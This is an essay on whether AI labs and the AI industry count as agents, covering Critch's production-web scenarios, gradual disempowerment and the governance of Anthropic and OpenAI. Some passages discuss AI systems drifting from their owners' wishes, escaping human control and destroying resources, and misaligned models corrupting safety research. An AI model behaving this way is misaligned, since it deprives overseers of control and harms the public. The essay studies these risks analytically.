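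Moen (2019) uses this gap in *Redundant Group Agency* to argue that a group may fail to be an agent even if its judgments are consistent. List and Pettit require an agent's beliefs to track the facts, and they describe the members as the group's "eyes and ears". Members with an interest in the result may give the group false information. Suppose all three members of the release committee know that the model passed its tests, but B and C think the safeguards are inadequate and want to stop the release. Neither knows how the others will vote on the safeguards, so both also vote that the model failed its tests. The committee's official finding is then that the model failed, though all three members know it passed.

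An observer who treats the committee as a rational agent can't explain this finding. The evidence was plain and took no effort to obtain, so the usual excuses for a false belief don't apply. To explain it, the observer has to look at the motives of B and C. In Dennett's terms, this means giving up the intentional stance towards the group and examining its parts, as one does with a machine that has broken down.

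Realists can answer that people also deceive themselves. Someone may ignore an obvious symptom out of fear of the diagnosis, and we still regard them as an agent. Moen responds that the two cases have different causes. Committee members can misinform a committee to get their way, whereas neurons have no aims of their own that they could pursue by misinforming a brain.

The more often this happens, the more it weakens realism. An agent can hold some false beliefs, and a group whose members rarely misreport would still be predictable. The example also requires B and C to be badly informed about each other, since their honest votes on the safeguards would have blocked the release anyway. Still, it is a reason to be careful with a lab's published findings, which may be better evidence of what its staff wanted to happen than of what they knew.

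### Intentions in individual heads

In *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990), John Searle rejects group agents but holds that acting together is more than a sum of private projects. The essay gave the phrase "collective intentionality" its current meaning. Searle treats "we intend to do this" as a primitive kind of intention, so no combination of "I intend" statements is equivalent to it. In his example, dancers performing in a park have such an intention, while people running from the rain do not.

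Searle also insists that all intentionality exists inside individual heads. A brain kept alive in a vat could in principle think "we intend", even if everyone else it had in mind were imaginary. *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality* (Zaibert 2003) quotes a passage in which Searle denies that collective intentions commit anyone to "some Hegelian world spirit". On this view, an engineer at a lab can sincerely think "we are building this carefully" while every colleague is only trying to finish first. The engineer's collective intention doesn't mean that the lab has one.

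According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, most participants in the debate accept some version of both claims and try to make them compatible. Schmid (2009), in *Overcoming the "Cartesian Brainwash"*, suspects that fear of the group mind led them to this position. Zaibert complains that Searle's remarks are too general to be of much help, even if they are true. Searle's remarks also do little to refute List's account, on which a system is an agent if it represents the world and acts on goals, whether or not it has a brain. Someone who already thinks that only brains have intentions will side with Searle, but his remarks give a functionalist little reason to.

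Kirk Ludwig's *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior* (2007) gives individualists a more detailed account. Like Searle, Ludwig traces the difference between acting as a group and acting separately to the individuals' intentions, and perhaps to their other attitudes. Ludwig therefore compares sentences about what "I" intend with sentences about what "we" intend to find out what the plural adds.

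"We sang the national anthem" can mean that each of us sang it, possibly on different days, or that there was a single performance and each of us was an agent of it. On Ludwig's analysis, the two readings differ in how many events there were, and neither adds a singer besides the people who sang. Intending to sing together is likewise a matter of what each person intends about the single performance. Similarly, "the lab's staff built the model" can be true because many people contributed to one project.

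A sentence such as "the lab signed the contract" is harder to treat in this way, because one executive signed and most of the staff did nothing. In his later work on institutions, Ludwig explains such cases by proxy agency, in which the executive's act counts as the lab's because other people have accepted the executive's role and the rules that define it. This works well for actions, but it is less natural for a judgment such as "the lab holds that the model is safe to release" when the judgment follows from votes on other questions and most members reject it. An individualist can still restate the judgment as a claim about votes, roles and rules. But that doesn't settle whether starting from the group's judgment would better predict what the lab does, which is the subject of the realists' argument from explanation.

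### Group agents as useful fictions

People who deny that groups are agents can still talk as if they were. Moen, a fictionalist, thinks such talk can be useful although it is not literally true. Pettit (2014) had already rejected three versions of this idea in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, and Moen defends all three.

On the expressive version, "the lab believes" is short for a claim about what its members believe. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin treated groups as agents only for brevity, and the philosopher Anthony Quinton called such talk "plainly metaphorical". Pettit objects that the members' attitudes may not add up to a coherent view that the phrase could stand for. Moen concedes that a group's judgments need not be a simple total of sincere opinions, but says they can still be the members' preferred result among those they could get,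 or the result the agenda setter intended.

The pragmatic version goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who held that a group can speak only through an authorised person or body. If the body is an assembly, the voice of the majority counts as the voice of everyone. Pettit answers that Hobbes overlooked the discursive dilemma, in which a majority contradicts itself and so can't give the group a usable voice. Moen agrees that Hobbes missed this, but thinks the dilemma only changes how individuals control the group's voice, because they must attend to the procedure and to one another.

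On the theoretical version, a model that treats states as players is a convenient device, and the scholars who use it usually don't think that a country is really an agent. Pettit relies here on Dennett's view that a system is an agent if we can reliably interpret it as one, so if the model succeeds, the country really is an agent. Moen appeals to another of Dennett's principles, that we should attribute no more intelligence or rationality to a system than we need to understand its behaviour. List and Pettit accept this principle too. If the members' preferences already explain what the group does, we don't need to attribute a separate set of beliefs and desires to the group.

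The two sides disagree about what "need" means. Realists can compare the eliminativist to Dennett's Martians, who can calculate the path of every particle but miss what many different movements have in common. Similarly, many different combinations of votes would have led the lab to the same decision. Moen can reply that a committee's members are already agents, so explaining a vote through their aims is nothing like calculating the paths of particles. That reply is convincing for a committee of three whose aims are known. It is less convincing for a company of several thousand people, most of whose aims no outsider knows, although even there the aims of a few executives may explain the decisions that matter.

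### What evolution adds

In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) argues against List and Pettit using the work of the developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello, who compares human infants with chimpanzees. Tomasello hypothesizes that human cooperation evolved in two steps. About two million years ago, a change in their surroundings forced early humans to hunt together or starve, and they became able to form a common goal with a partner and divide the roles. About 150,000 years ago, as groups grew too large for everyone to know everyone else, people came to rely on shared conventions that let strangers coordinate.

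At each step the theory describes what individuals can do and expect of one another. Spiegel concludes that a group is a set of individuals who have synchronised their intentions, and that science does not need a further entity. When majority votes contradict one another, Spiegel would say that the members have so far failed to form a group view and can try again with a different rule. On this account, realists who infer an autonomous agent from this failure are assuming what they set out to prove.

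List and Pettit often support their inference with an analogy, in which a group agent depends on its members as a mind depends on neurons. Spiegel thinks the analogy fails because we have independent reasons to believe in minds and no scientific theory that derives them from neurons, while social science can already explain much collective behaviour through individuals. List and Pettit acknowledge that we describe both groups and their members in terms of beliefs and desires but don't describe neurons that way, though they don't think this difference undermines the comparison.

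Spiegel prefers a comparison with thermodynamics, whose laws are convenient but reduce to facts about particles. That comparison doesn't clearly favour the eliminativist, because a gas still has a temperature even though the motion of its particles explains it. Tomasello's evidence is about how people became able to cooperate. It makes a mysterious group spirit unnecessary, but List and Pettit never proposed one. Experiments with infants and chimpanzees can't show whether a company with accounts, budgets and a board meets the conditions for agency.

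### A chartered company and the AI industry

Strategic voting is mainly a problem for the claim that companies are agents. Realists base this claim on the procedures that turn members' judgments into company decisions, so evidence that insiders manipulate those procedures would weaken it. The AI development ecosystem has no such procedure to manipulate. Labs, chip makers and governments don't submit judgments to any common body, and nothing corrects the result when their plans conflict. Realists therefore have no starting point for arguing that the ecosystem has formed a view of its own.

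Most of the other objections count more heavily against the ecosystem. Pettit accepts that talk of what the bond market or the electorate wants can be metaphorical, and the AI industry is organised much more like a bond market than like a company. Spiegel holds that people form a group only if they agree, at least tacitly, to be one. Employees do this when they join a lab, but the lab's competitors and regulators don't see themselves as part of a group with it. The ecosystem looks more like the chimpanzee hunts that Tomasello describes. The chimpanzees coordinate their positions as they close in on a monkey, but each wants the prey for itself and tries to grab the whole carcass once they have caught it.

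Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how a group agent could come into existence. On Pettit's theory, people form one by undertaking to reason as a group, but only an existing group agent seems able to take that step. A company's founders can plausibly avoid this problem by agreeing, as individuals, on a charter setting out who decides what, which later members can follow. Nobody has drawn up a charter for the AI industry, and competing labs have little reason to let a common procedure overrule them.

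Fictionalism also has different consequences for labs and for the industry. If only individuals are agents, an economist who models each lab as a player is already using a fiction, though one that saves a great deal of work. Treating the whole industry as a single agent would add another fiction, because the labs that make it up are themselves only fictional agents. This would be worth doing only if it predicted something that the model of competing labs does not.

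## The case that competition steers AI development without being an agent

An industry can follow a predictable course without any agent choosing it. If every lab that slows down loses customers to one that doesn't, AI will keep advancing at much the same pace whichever labs are in front. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes robust agent-agnostic processes, which tend to run their course regardless of which agents carry out which steps. If AI development is a process of this kind, outsiders can predict much of its course without assuming the industry has beliefs or goals.

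### Processes that don't depend on who carries them out

Critch's simplest example of a robust, agent-agnostic process is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the walkers change places on the way, and whoever is in front picks the route. Critch adds that the easiest way to keep one person from going may be to talk the whole group out of it.

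The example explains the two terms but is a poor guide to competition. The walkers all want to reach the restaurant, so most philosophers would say they share an intention to go there. But Critch's main stories are about an outcome that nobody wants.

In these stories, technology companies sell software that can do managers' jobs, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another and form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. Humans get cheap goods and see little reason to object. By the time they realise that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the web too much to shut it down. Critch tells the story in several versions:

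| Version | What companies automate first | How banks and governments respond |
|---|---|---|
| Management first | Managers' jobs, sometimes including the chief executive's | Companies abandon banks for digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail |
| Engineering first | Programming, with management software later | Regulators fail in the same way |
| Banks adapt | Managers' jobs | Some banks automate too, and countries with strict rules relax them or fall behind |
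| Fast | Deal-making, by software organisations that trade in a new digital currency | Governments hesitate because the organisations hand out free houses and food |

Every version ends with machines using up or destroying things humans need to survive, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. In the fast version, factories are building more factories after little more than a year. Critch thinks competitive pressure to produce is in the background of all four versions. War can work similarly. If two countries deter each other with threats of total retaliation, a false alarm can destroy both, whether a machine launches the weapons or officials do so on a machine's advice.

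The stories illustrate robustness but aren't evidence for it, since Critch wrote every version to end the same way. The argument depends on the mechanism behind them. Critch suggests that a robust process probably has a control loop, or feedback that keeps it on course. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating when the room gets too cold. Competition has a similar effect. When a company keeps human managers who slow it down, faster rivals take its customers, and automation continues to spread.

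Unlike a thermostat, which has a setting for the temperature it maintains, a market has no setting for automation. Customers compare prices and companies compare profits, and none of them has to aim at replacing human managers. Critch doesn't attribute beliefs or goals to the market as a whole, so the account gives no reason to think that the market meets List's conditions for agency. Whether the market behaves as if it were maximising some quantity is a separate, mathematical question.

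### Why Critch doesn't call these processes agents

Critch advises against treating robust agent-agnostic processes as agents, saying it would cause more confusion than it is worth. If the production web destroyed humanity, one could blame the combined behaviour of many agents, none of them mainly responsible, or the competitive pressure that gradually excluded humans from control. Critch thinks these explanations are compatible, as chemical and biological descriptions of the human body are, and that each suggests its own remedies.

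For readers who want to think of such processes as agents anyway, Critch offers an informal definition. An agent is a robust agent-agnostic process running on other "host" agents if:

- its cartesian boundary, which separates the agent from its surroundings, cuts across the boundaries of the hosts; and
- it tends to keep functioning when somebody interferes with it at the level of one host.

A company seems to fit the definition of a robust agent-agnostic process. Its boundary includes its employees' work but not their private lives, and it usually survives if any one of them resigns. But we can't use the definition to decide whether competition between AI labs is an agent, because it only specifies when something that is already an agent is also a robust agent-agnostic process. Persistence alone doesn't make something an agent. A traffic jam can last for hours while individual cars enter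 and leave it, but it has no goals.

### Would companies act against their own shareholders?

One admirer of Critch's post doubted its assumption that companies in much of the economy always make the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against companies that automate.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more basic objection in the comments. If each company's AI were aligned, meaning it did what the company's owners wanted, the company would still automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could. But it would do so for its shareholders, who need air and water like everyone else. Christiano asked at what point such a company would use its resources against their interests. Competition may force companies to produce and invest a great deal, but it doesn't determine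 what anyone does with the proceeds.

Christiano saw two ways something in the story could come to value production for its own sake. Somebody's AI could be misaligned, or a new goal-directed system could have formed that is distinct from both the companies and the web, though Critch hadn't described one. Anyone who claims that the AI industry wants something should likewise be able to say which members have that goal, or describe the separate agent that has it.

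Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his example, a company's board has an automated chief executive that serves it well and regularly checks in with it. The check-ins slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them, even though the AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch accepted that this is a failure of bargaining and that the stories should have made this clearer. The companies serve humans less and less, even though no AI disobeys its board and each board approves every step.

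Christiano answered that an AI is plainly misaligned if it keeps its owners happy with each decision while drifting away from what they really want. He and Critch also disagreed about how much a company would lose by looking after humans. Christiano imagined someone who saves 95% of their income in a world where the average is 99%, and estimated that their share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is closer to a third, which helps Christiano's case.) Critch thought that small advantages could matter much more early on. If some companies in one country put efficiency above everything, that country may pull ahead, and its rivals may then have to allow the same.

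Another commenter, Carl Shulman, argued that a few governments control enough of the world economy to force a slowdown, and that well-aligned AI advisers would warn them if extinction was coming. Critch was less confident. In the same discussion, he estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out.

Christiano's objection seems right about the stories as Critch first told them, because they don't explain why shareholders would let their own companies destroy the air they breathe. Critch's reply supplies a mechanism, but the outcome then depends on how large an advantage cutting corners gives and whether boards or governments can agree to stop. Both sides can settle these questions without deciding whether the market has goals.

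### How whole societies could drift

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from companies to the economy, culture and states. They call a system aligned to the degree that it gives humans what they want, so an economy can be misaligned without wanting anything itself. They think these three systems currently serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because the systems can't function without human work and thought.

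In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received around 60% of national output for over a century. Workers spend their wages on things they want, so companies profit by making those things. If AI did most of the work, workers would receive a smaller share of output, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

States also depend on their citizens, who pay taxes, serve in armies and staff government offices. Governments that rely on oil revenue can give their citizens less attention, and a government that relied on taxes from AI companies might do the same. It might also have less to fear from protest if machines did the policing, because human police officers and soldiers can refuse orders.

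The argument about culture is more speculative. An ideology that destroys the people who hold it usually dies out with them, which limits the harm it can do. That limit would disappear if AI systems could keep ideas in circulation without human believers. The paper's early and mostly harmless example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, their writing became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies.

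Using one of these systems to correct another may not protect people's influence. If governments taxed AI companies and gave the money to citizens, for example, citizens would depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer need their work. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose influence without anyone planning it, as companies, officials and consumers respond to their own incentives.

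This partly answers Christiano. An aligned company serves its owners, but most people live mainly on wages and may have no claim on it. Even owners might not be safe, since English landowners started from a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution.

The three systems differ in how well they fit the idea of a group agent. The paper warns that states could come to pursue their own survival at their citizens' expense. Realists can take this literally, because they already count states as agents with goals that could change. An economy that drifts away from human interests is different because, on this account, it never had goals of its own.

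### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the danger worse. They leave out conflict and collective action, and so treat people as onlookers. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many workers threatened by AI are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

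Jedlička also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union regulates markets more strictly than the United States and offers workers more protection, while the Chinese government can directly control how companies use AI. Early decisions can have lasting effects, as when an 1846 act of Parliament settled which railway gauge most of Britain would use.

Expectations can themselves cause events. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will and rush to withdraw their money. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by people expecting AI to reach some decisive threshold, whether or not it ever does. Predictions of disempowerment could also turn out false because they provoke people to prevent it.

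Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, elections and revolutions, so the charge that their earlier paper has only one kind of feedback is too strong. But they argue that these will become less effective as AI replaces workers and soldiers, so the disagreement is largely about timing. Resistance is most likely to work while companies and states still need people, and Kulveit and colleagues say little about what an organised backlash in that period could achieve. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any upheaval.

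Critch could be right about competition even if a backlash succeeded. A robust agent-agnostic process continues when one participant drops out or someone else takes over a step, but it might not continue if most participants changed course together. Critch makes the same point about the walkers. The critique is still a reason not to treat the outcome as inevitable.

### Could the whole ecosystem be an agent?

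A bolder view is that the AI development ecosystem already is an agent, or could become one. Jan Kulveit, first author of the disempowerment paper, has called for a theory of agents made up of other agents. The main examples in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Kulveit's edited conversation with the AI model Claude, are corporations with their departments, states with their citizens, and multicellular organisms. Kulveit admits to lacking a satisfactory account of what separates a real "superagent" from a mere collection of agents. Kulveit's working test, based on Dennett's intentional stance, is whether it is useful to model both the whole and its parts as agents.

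Kulveit wants a mathematical theory that represents agents at every level, such as a person and the company they work for, by the same type of object. It should also describe conflicts between levels, such as a company becoming more of an agent while its employees become less so. Existing theories meet only some of these demands. List and Pettit's theory of judgment aggregation, for instance, doesn't describe how a group acts on its judgments.

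A reader of Kulveit's dialogue responded with a small model in which two agents don't together form a third. Each of two players chooses heads, tails or a coin flip. A player counts as intending a choice if some set of beliefs and desires would make it the single best one. Flipping a coin can be best for a player who expects the other to counter any fixed choice, so each player can intend to flip. The pair can't intend both flips, because they make all four combinations equally likely, and whatever the pair wants, it would do at least as well by picking its favourite combination. The pair can count as having an intention if both players choose heads, so the test is rather easy to pass. But the model shows that a collection of agents can fail to be an agent even when every member is one.

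*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), considers how AI might progress from human-level ability to outperforming large organisations of people. One possible route is for many AI agents to combine into group agents, such as fully automated corporations, which may have beliefs and goals distinct from those of their members. AI agents could have advantages over people in forming such groups, because they may be copies of a single model with the same goals, and an AI chief executive might be able to talk to every worker directly instead of through layers of managers.

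The same authors also describe economies in which AI agents coordinate through prices and auctions. They list both routes under the heading of group agent formation, but compare the economies to financial markets, not companies. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two more sharply. They argue that general intelligence might first appear across a network of specialised AI agents that pass tasks to one another, which would make it a "state of affairs" and not an entity. To detect this, they suggest checking whether the network routinely solves problems that none of its members could solve alone. That would be evidence of the network's abilities but would not show that it has goals, just as a market price can reflect more information than any trader has without the market having a use for that information.

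Wired described the interlocking AI companies as one "blob", and Jedlička similarly writes of a "tech-industrial complex" of large technology companies, banks, investors, research organisations and government agencies. Shared investments and supply contracts give these organisations some common interests, and they may lobby for the same policies, but each can still pursue its own goals.

### What the ecosystem would have to show

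Biologists face a similar question, because they often describe both organisms and evolution as if they had goals. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher Samir Okasha (2022) explains that Darwin's theory rules out evolution heading towards a goal but allows that organisms behave in goal-directed ways. A swallow flies south to reach a warmer climate, but natural selection did not set out to make swallows. This suggests treating AI labs like organisms and competition between them like natural selection. On this view, competition can favour labs that pursue growth even though competition itself has no goal.

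Outward behaviour may not be enough to tell the two apart. Okasha discusses two signs of goal-directedness proposed by the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Plasticity means a system can reach the same goal by different routes and from different starting points. Persistence means it adjusts internally to keep moving towards its goal when something disturbs it, as the human body does to keep its blood at about 90% water.

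AI development appears somewhat able to reach the same result by different routes and to recover from disruption. Genewein and colleagues suggest that researchers may work harder on new algorithms if making models larger stops producing gains. If one lab closed, its rivals could hire its staff and buy its computers. But a marble in a bowl also ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, and returns there after a push. Nagel added a condition to keep such cases from counting as goal-directed, but Okasha finds that condition somewhat obscure. Someone who thinks competition merely pushes labs in one direction could say the industry is more like the marble than a living body that regulates itself.

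Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* sets a more demanding condition, which Okasha calls unity of purpose. It makes sense to treat an organism as an agent only if its evolved traits work together towards a single overall goal. A bird's wings, eyes and nest-building all help it survive and reproduce. The unity starts to break down when genes within an organism compete, for example when a gene gets into more than its fair share of sperm while making the animal less fertile.

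A lab can come reasonably close to unity of purpose. Its researchers, engineers and sales staff may quarrel, but they contribute to the same products, and managers can overrule a team that harms the rest. The ecosystem falls well short. Chip makers profit from high prices that labs want to avoid, rival labs gain from each other's failures, and governments restrict sales that chip makers want to make. All of them may contribute to faster AI development without sharing it as a purpose. To show unity of purpose, the ecosystem would need some way to stop its members from benefiting at the expense of the whole. To meet List's conditions, it would also need something that represented the common goal and guided what the members did.

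This could change, as it did when multicellular life evolved. The cells of the first multicellular organisms descended from cells that lived and competed on their own, and bodies now have many ways of keeping their cells from competing. A merger of the leading labs, or a common authority that decided how many chips each lab could have, would make the industry somewhat more like an agent. Fiercer competition would make the industry less like an agent, even if it also made Critch's process harder to stop.

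## Whether a lab and its models form one agent

An AI lab is more plausibly an agent than the AI industry is, because a lab's managers can settle its internal conflicts, while nobody can do this for the whole industry. Whether a particular lab qualifies depends on who forms its judgments, what determines its goals and who acts for it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a useful test case because it had to disclose its control structure in October 2026, shortly before it sold shares to the public. Models now do much of the work inside labs, which makes the question harder to answer.

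### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before first selling shares to the public, describes several groups with different powers. The most unusual is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company.

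| Group | Power | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | Has no vote on general shareholder matters |
| Seven co-founders | Cast 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors | Lose this power once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days |
| Public shareholders | Cast the other 49.9% | Can't change a result on which most founders agree |
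| Employees | Vote on a few special matters | Have no say on general matters through their special shares |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Share in the profits | Have almost no votes |

The trust's majority on the board is less secure than it looks. One of its four directors holds a "designated" seat, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). If the trust appoints that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold its approval and let the employees decide by a vote. Without that seat, the trust and the founders would each have chosen three directors. The committee's members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule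 the trust if the employees side with them.

One of the trust's four board seats was vacant in October 2026, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three others. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that under the rules before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was one of the three directors the trust had not chosen, so those three could have won any vote that split the board between the two groups.

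### Testing Anthropic against the conditions for agency

Anthropic easily meets the condition that an agent must be able to act. Executives sign contracts in its name, and staff and models carry out its projects. Its judgments and goals are harder to identify.

The board could form judgments for the company, since it has members, a voting rule and reports to vote on. But it isn't clear that the board decides the most important questions. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the legal scholar Kevin Frazier could not recall any explicit requirement to defer to the board on whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model. The board has a two-member safety and risk committee, but that alone doesn't show that the committee's findings are binding. If executives can ignore them, the realists' argument from voting procedures does not apply.

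The voting rule for the founders' share ensures that Anthropic reaches a decision on each question, but not that its decisions are consistent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most founders can't agree on how to vote, the votes attached to their share follow the split among the public's shares. Suppose the founders agree to approve a merger but disagree about issuing the new shares to pay for it. The public shareholders would then decide whether to issue the shares, and they might vote no. Anthropic would have committed itself to a purchase while refusing the means to pay for it. Presumably the board would have to reconcile the two results before the company could act on them.

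Anthropic's legal purpose does little to determine its goals. Directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The law doesn't specify how much profit to give up for a given gain in safety. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that courts rarely second-guess this balance when directors act with care and have no conflict of interest. Almost any policy is therefore compatible with the purpose, so it is a poor basis for predicting what Anthropic will do.

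The company's plans and conduct are more informative. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. That suggests a goal of staying at the front. But Anthropic has also refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded in February 2026 by telling all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). An observer who thought Anthropic's only goal was to grow as fast as possible would probably have expected it to give in. A company can aim both to stay at the front and to prevent certain uses of its models and still be an agent, provided it has a fairly stable way of choosing between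 these goals.

An eliminativist could reply that these are just the founders' goals. This is hard to rule out now, because the founders run the company and gave it a purpose they believe in. But they don't choose most of the directors, and they designed the structure to outlast them. When their special share lapses, the trust will keep its power to elect a majority of the board, and directors will start serving staggered three-year terms. If Anthropic kept making the same trade-offs under people who had never met its founders, the case that it has goals of its own would be much stronger.

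### How OpenAI's structure differs

OpenAI's business has also been a public benefit corporation since October 2025, but the non-profit OpenAI Foundation formally controls it. The Foundation owns only 26% of the company but can appoint and remove every director. On paper, this gives OpenAI a clearer source of goals than Anthropic has, because no founders' share or public vote can put a rival group on the board.

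In practice, many people sit on both the foundation's board and the company's, so when one board checks the other, the same people are often reviewing their own decisions. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for such directors not to be dazzled by potential profits. Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's safety committee, is an exception and serves only on the foundation's board. Another is Paul Christiano, who argued with Critch over whether aligned companies would harm their own shareholders. He joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and observes the company's board without a vote.

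OpenAI also has a more explicit procedure for releasing models:

1. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards.
2. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated substitute decides whether the model is safe enough.
3. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

The procedure resembles the unanimity rule for a release committee, because either Altman or the safety committee can stop a model's release. This doesn't show that OpenAI forms judgments of its own. If the committee never intervenes, every release matches Altman's view, and if it blocks a release, its members get the outcome they want. The best evidence for a separate company judgment would be OpenAI withholding a model because the model missed a written threshold, even though Altman and most of the committee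 wanted to release it.

### Agency in separate parts

An effective agent needs goals, an understanding of its situation, an ability to plan, and a means of acting, but these can come from different systems. An athlete who follows a coach's programme supplies the goal and the effort, while the coach supplies the plan. When a doctor treats an unconscious patient, the patient's wishes provide the goal and the doctor supplies the rest. This is decomposed agency, and companies have always depended on it. A corporation as a legal entity can't think, so directors plan for it, employees tell them what is happening, and the charter supplies at least part of the goal.

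An AI model can fill some of these roles while people fill the others. Suppose a lab's board sets a target for the next model, and managers ask the current model to work out which experiments to run to reach it. Staff approve the plan, and copies of the model write the code. Even if the model doesn't want the target and the board doesn't understand the plan, the lab and the model together could still meet List's conditions, because the combined system has a goal, a picture of its surroundings and the means to act on both.

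Whether a lab and its models form one agent depends more on how the parts are connected than on where they are. The board's target works as the system's goal if it shapes what the model plans and the plan shapes what the lab does. Pasting the company's mission into every request doesn't make it a goal if the model would produce the same plans without it. Researchers could check this by changing the stated goal and seeing whether the plans change, which is much easier to do with a model than with a department of people.

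A planner can distort the goal it serves. A management consultant, for example, may favour a plan that calls for more consulting. A model without such a motive could still bias the result by what it leaves out. If it never suggests delaying a release, managers who choose from its suggestions may never consider a delay. The model would then influence the lab's decisions without having a goal of its own.

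### What role a model plays in a lab

For its Oxford workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, the Institute for Ethics in AI asked whether AI systems could be members of group agents. A model might instead be only an instrument, or it might shape the group's decisions without being a member.

| Role | What the model does | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Does tasks that people set and check | An equally capable model would lead the lab to the same decisions |
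| Part of the decision process | Supplies judgments or plans that the lab acts on without an independent check | An equally capable model with different training would lead to different decisions |
| Member with goals of its own | Contributes to the lab's decisions while pursuing an aim beyond its assigned task | It pursues the same aim across many tasks, finds another route when blocked, and sacrifices some success at the assigned task |

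The comparison has to be with an equally capable model, because a broken thermometer would also change a lab's decisions, and nobody would call the thermometer part of the lab's management. Working thermometers give the same reading, but two capable models may give different answers about whether a safeguard is adequate. If the lab acts on the answer from whichever model it happens to use, that model's judgment has become part of how the lab decides.

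Having goals isn't enough to make something a member of a group agent. A guard dog has goals, but it isn't a member of the company that keeps it, because the company doesn't treat its opinions as reasons to act. Similarly, a model that secretly pursued its own aim while fixing software bugs would be an agent inside the lab, possibly a dangerous one, but not a member of the group agent. Gilbert's account of acting together is harder for a model to satisfy than List's conditions, because it requires participants to openly express readiness for a joint commitment. It is unclear whether a model's statement that it is happy to help counts.

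The important question is whether the model now pursues a goal when nobody has asked it to. Experiments on teams of AI agents can test this more directly than anything in a company's accounts. It matters little that a lab gave the model that goal through training, since people also get many of their values from parents, schools and employers.

Published figures on how much labs use their models mostly measure labour. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, and that a typical engineer shipped about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that AI also wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Both can be true because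 a model can write nearly all of a program whose purpose and design a person chose. The figures suggest that models mostly work as tools in programming. However, the 88% could include very different amounts of human involvement, since rewriting half of a change and answering a single question might both count as contributing.

Research is a stronger case for the second role. In its filing, Anthropic tells investors that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research", and that misaligned behaviour could undermine this work or introduce flaws into the training of future models. If Claude ran the tests for the three-person release committee and wrote the only report on them, a mistake in the report could mislead all three members. List and Pettit describe a group's members as its eyes and ears, but here all three would depend on the same source of information.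 Adding members would help only if some of them had another source.

How a lab credits its models is weaker evidence. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that Anthropic lists Claude as an author of mathematics papers, while OpenAI signs such papers as a company. OpenAI's practice fits the view that its models' actions are the company's own, as an executive's signature is. Anthropic's practice marks Claude as a separate contributor. But a company can credit a tool for publicity or leave a real contributor unnamed, and neither practice shows whose judgment decided which problem to work on.

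### Labs as misaligned AI

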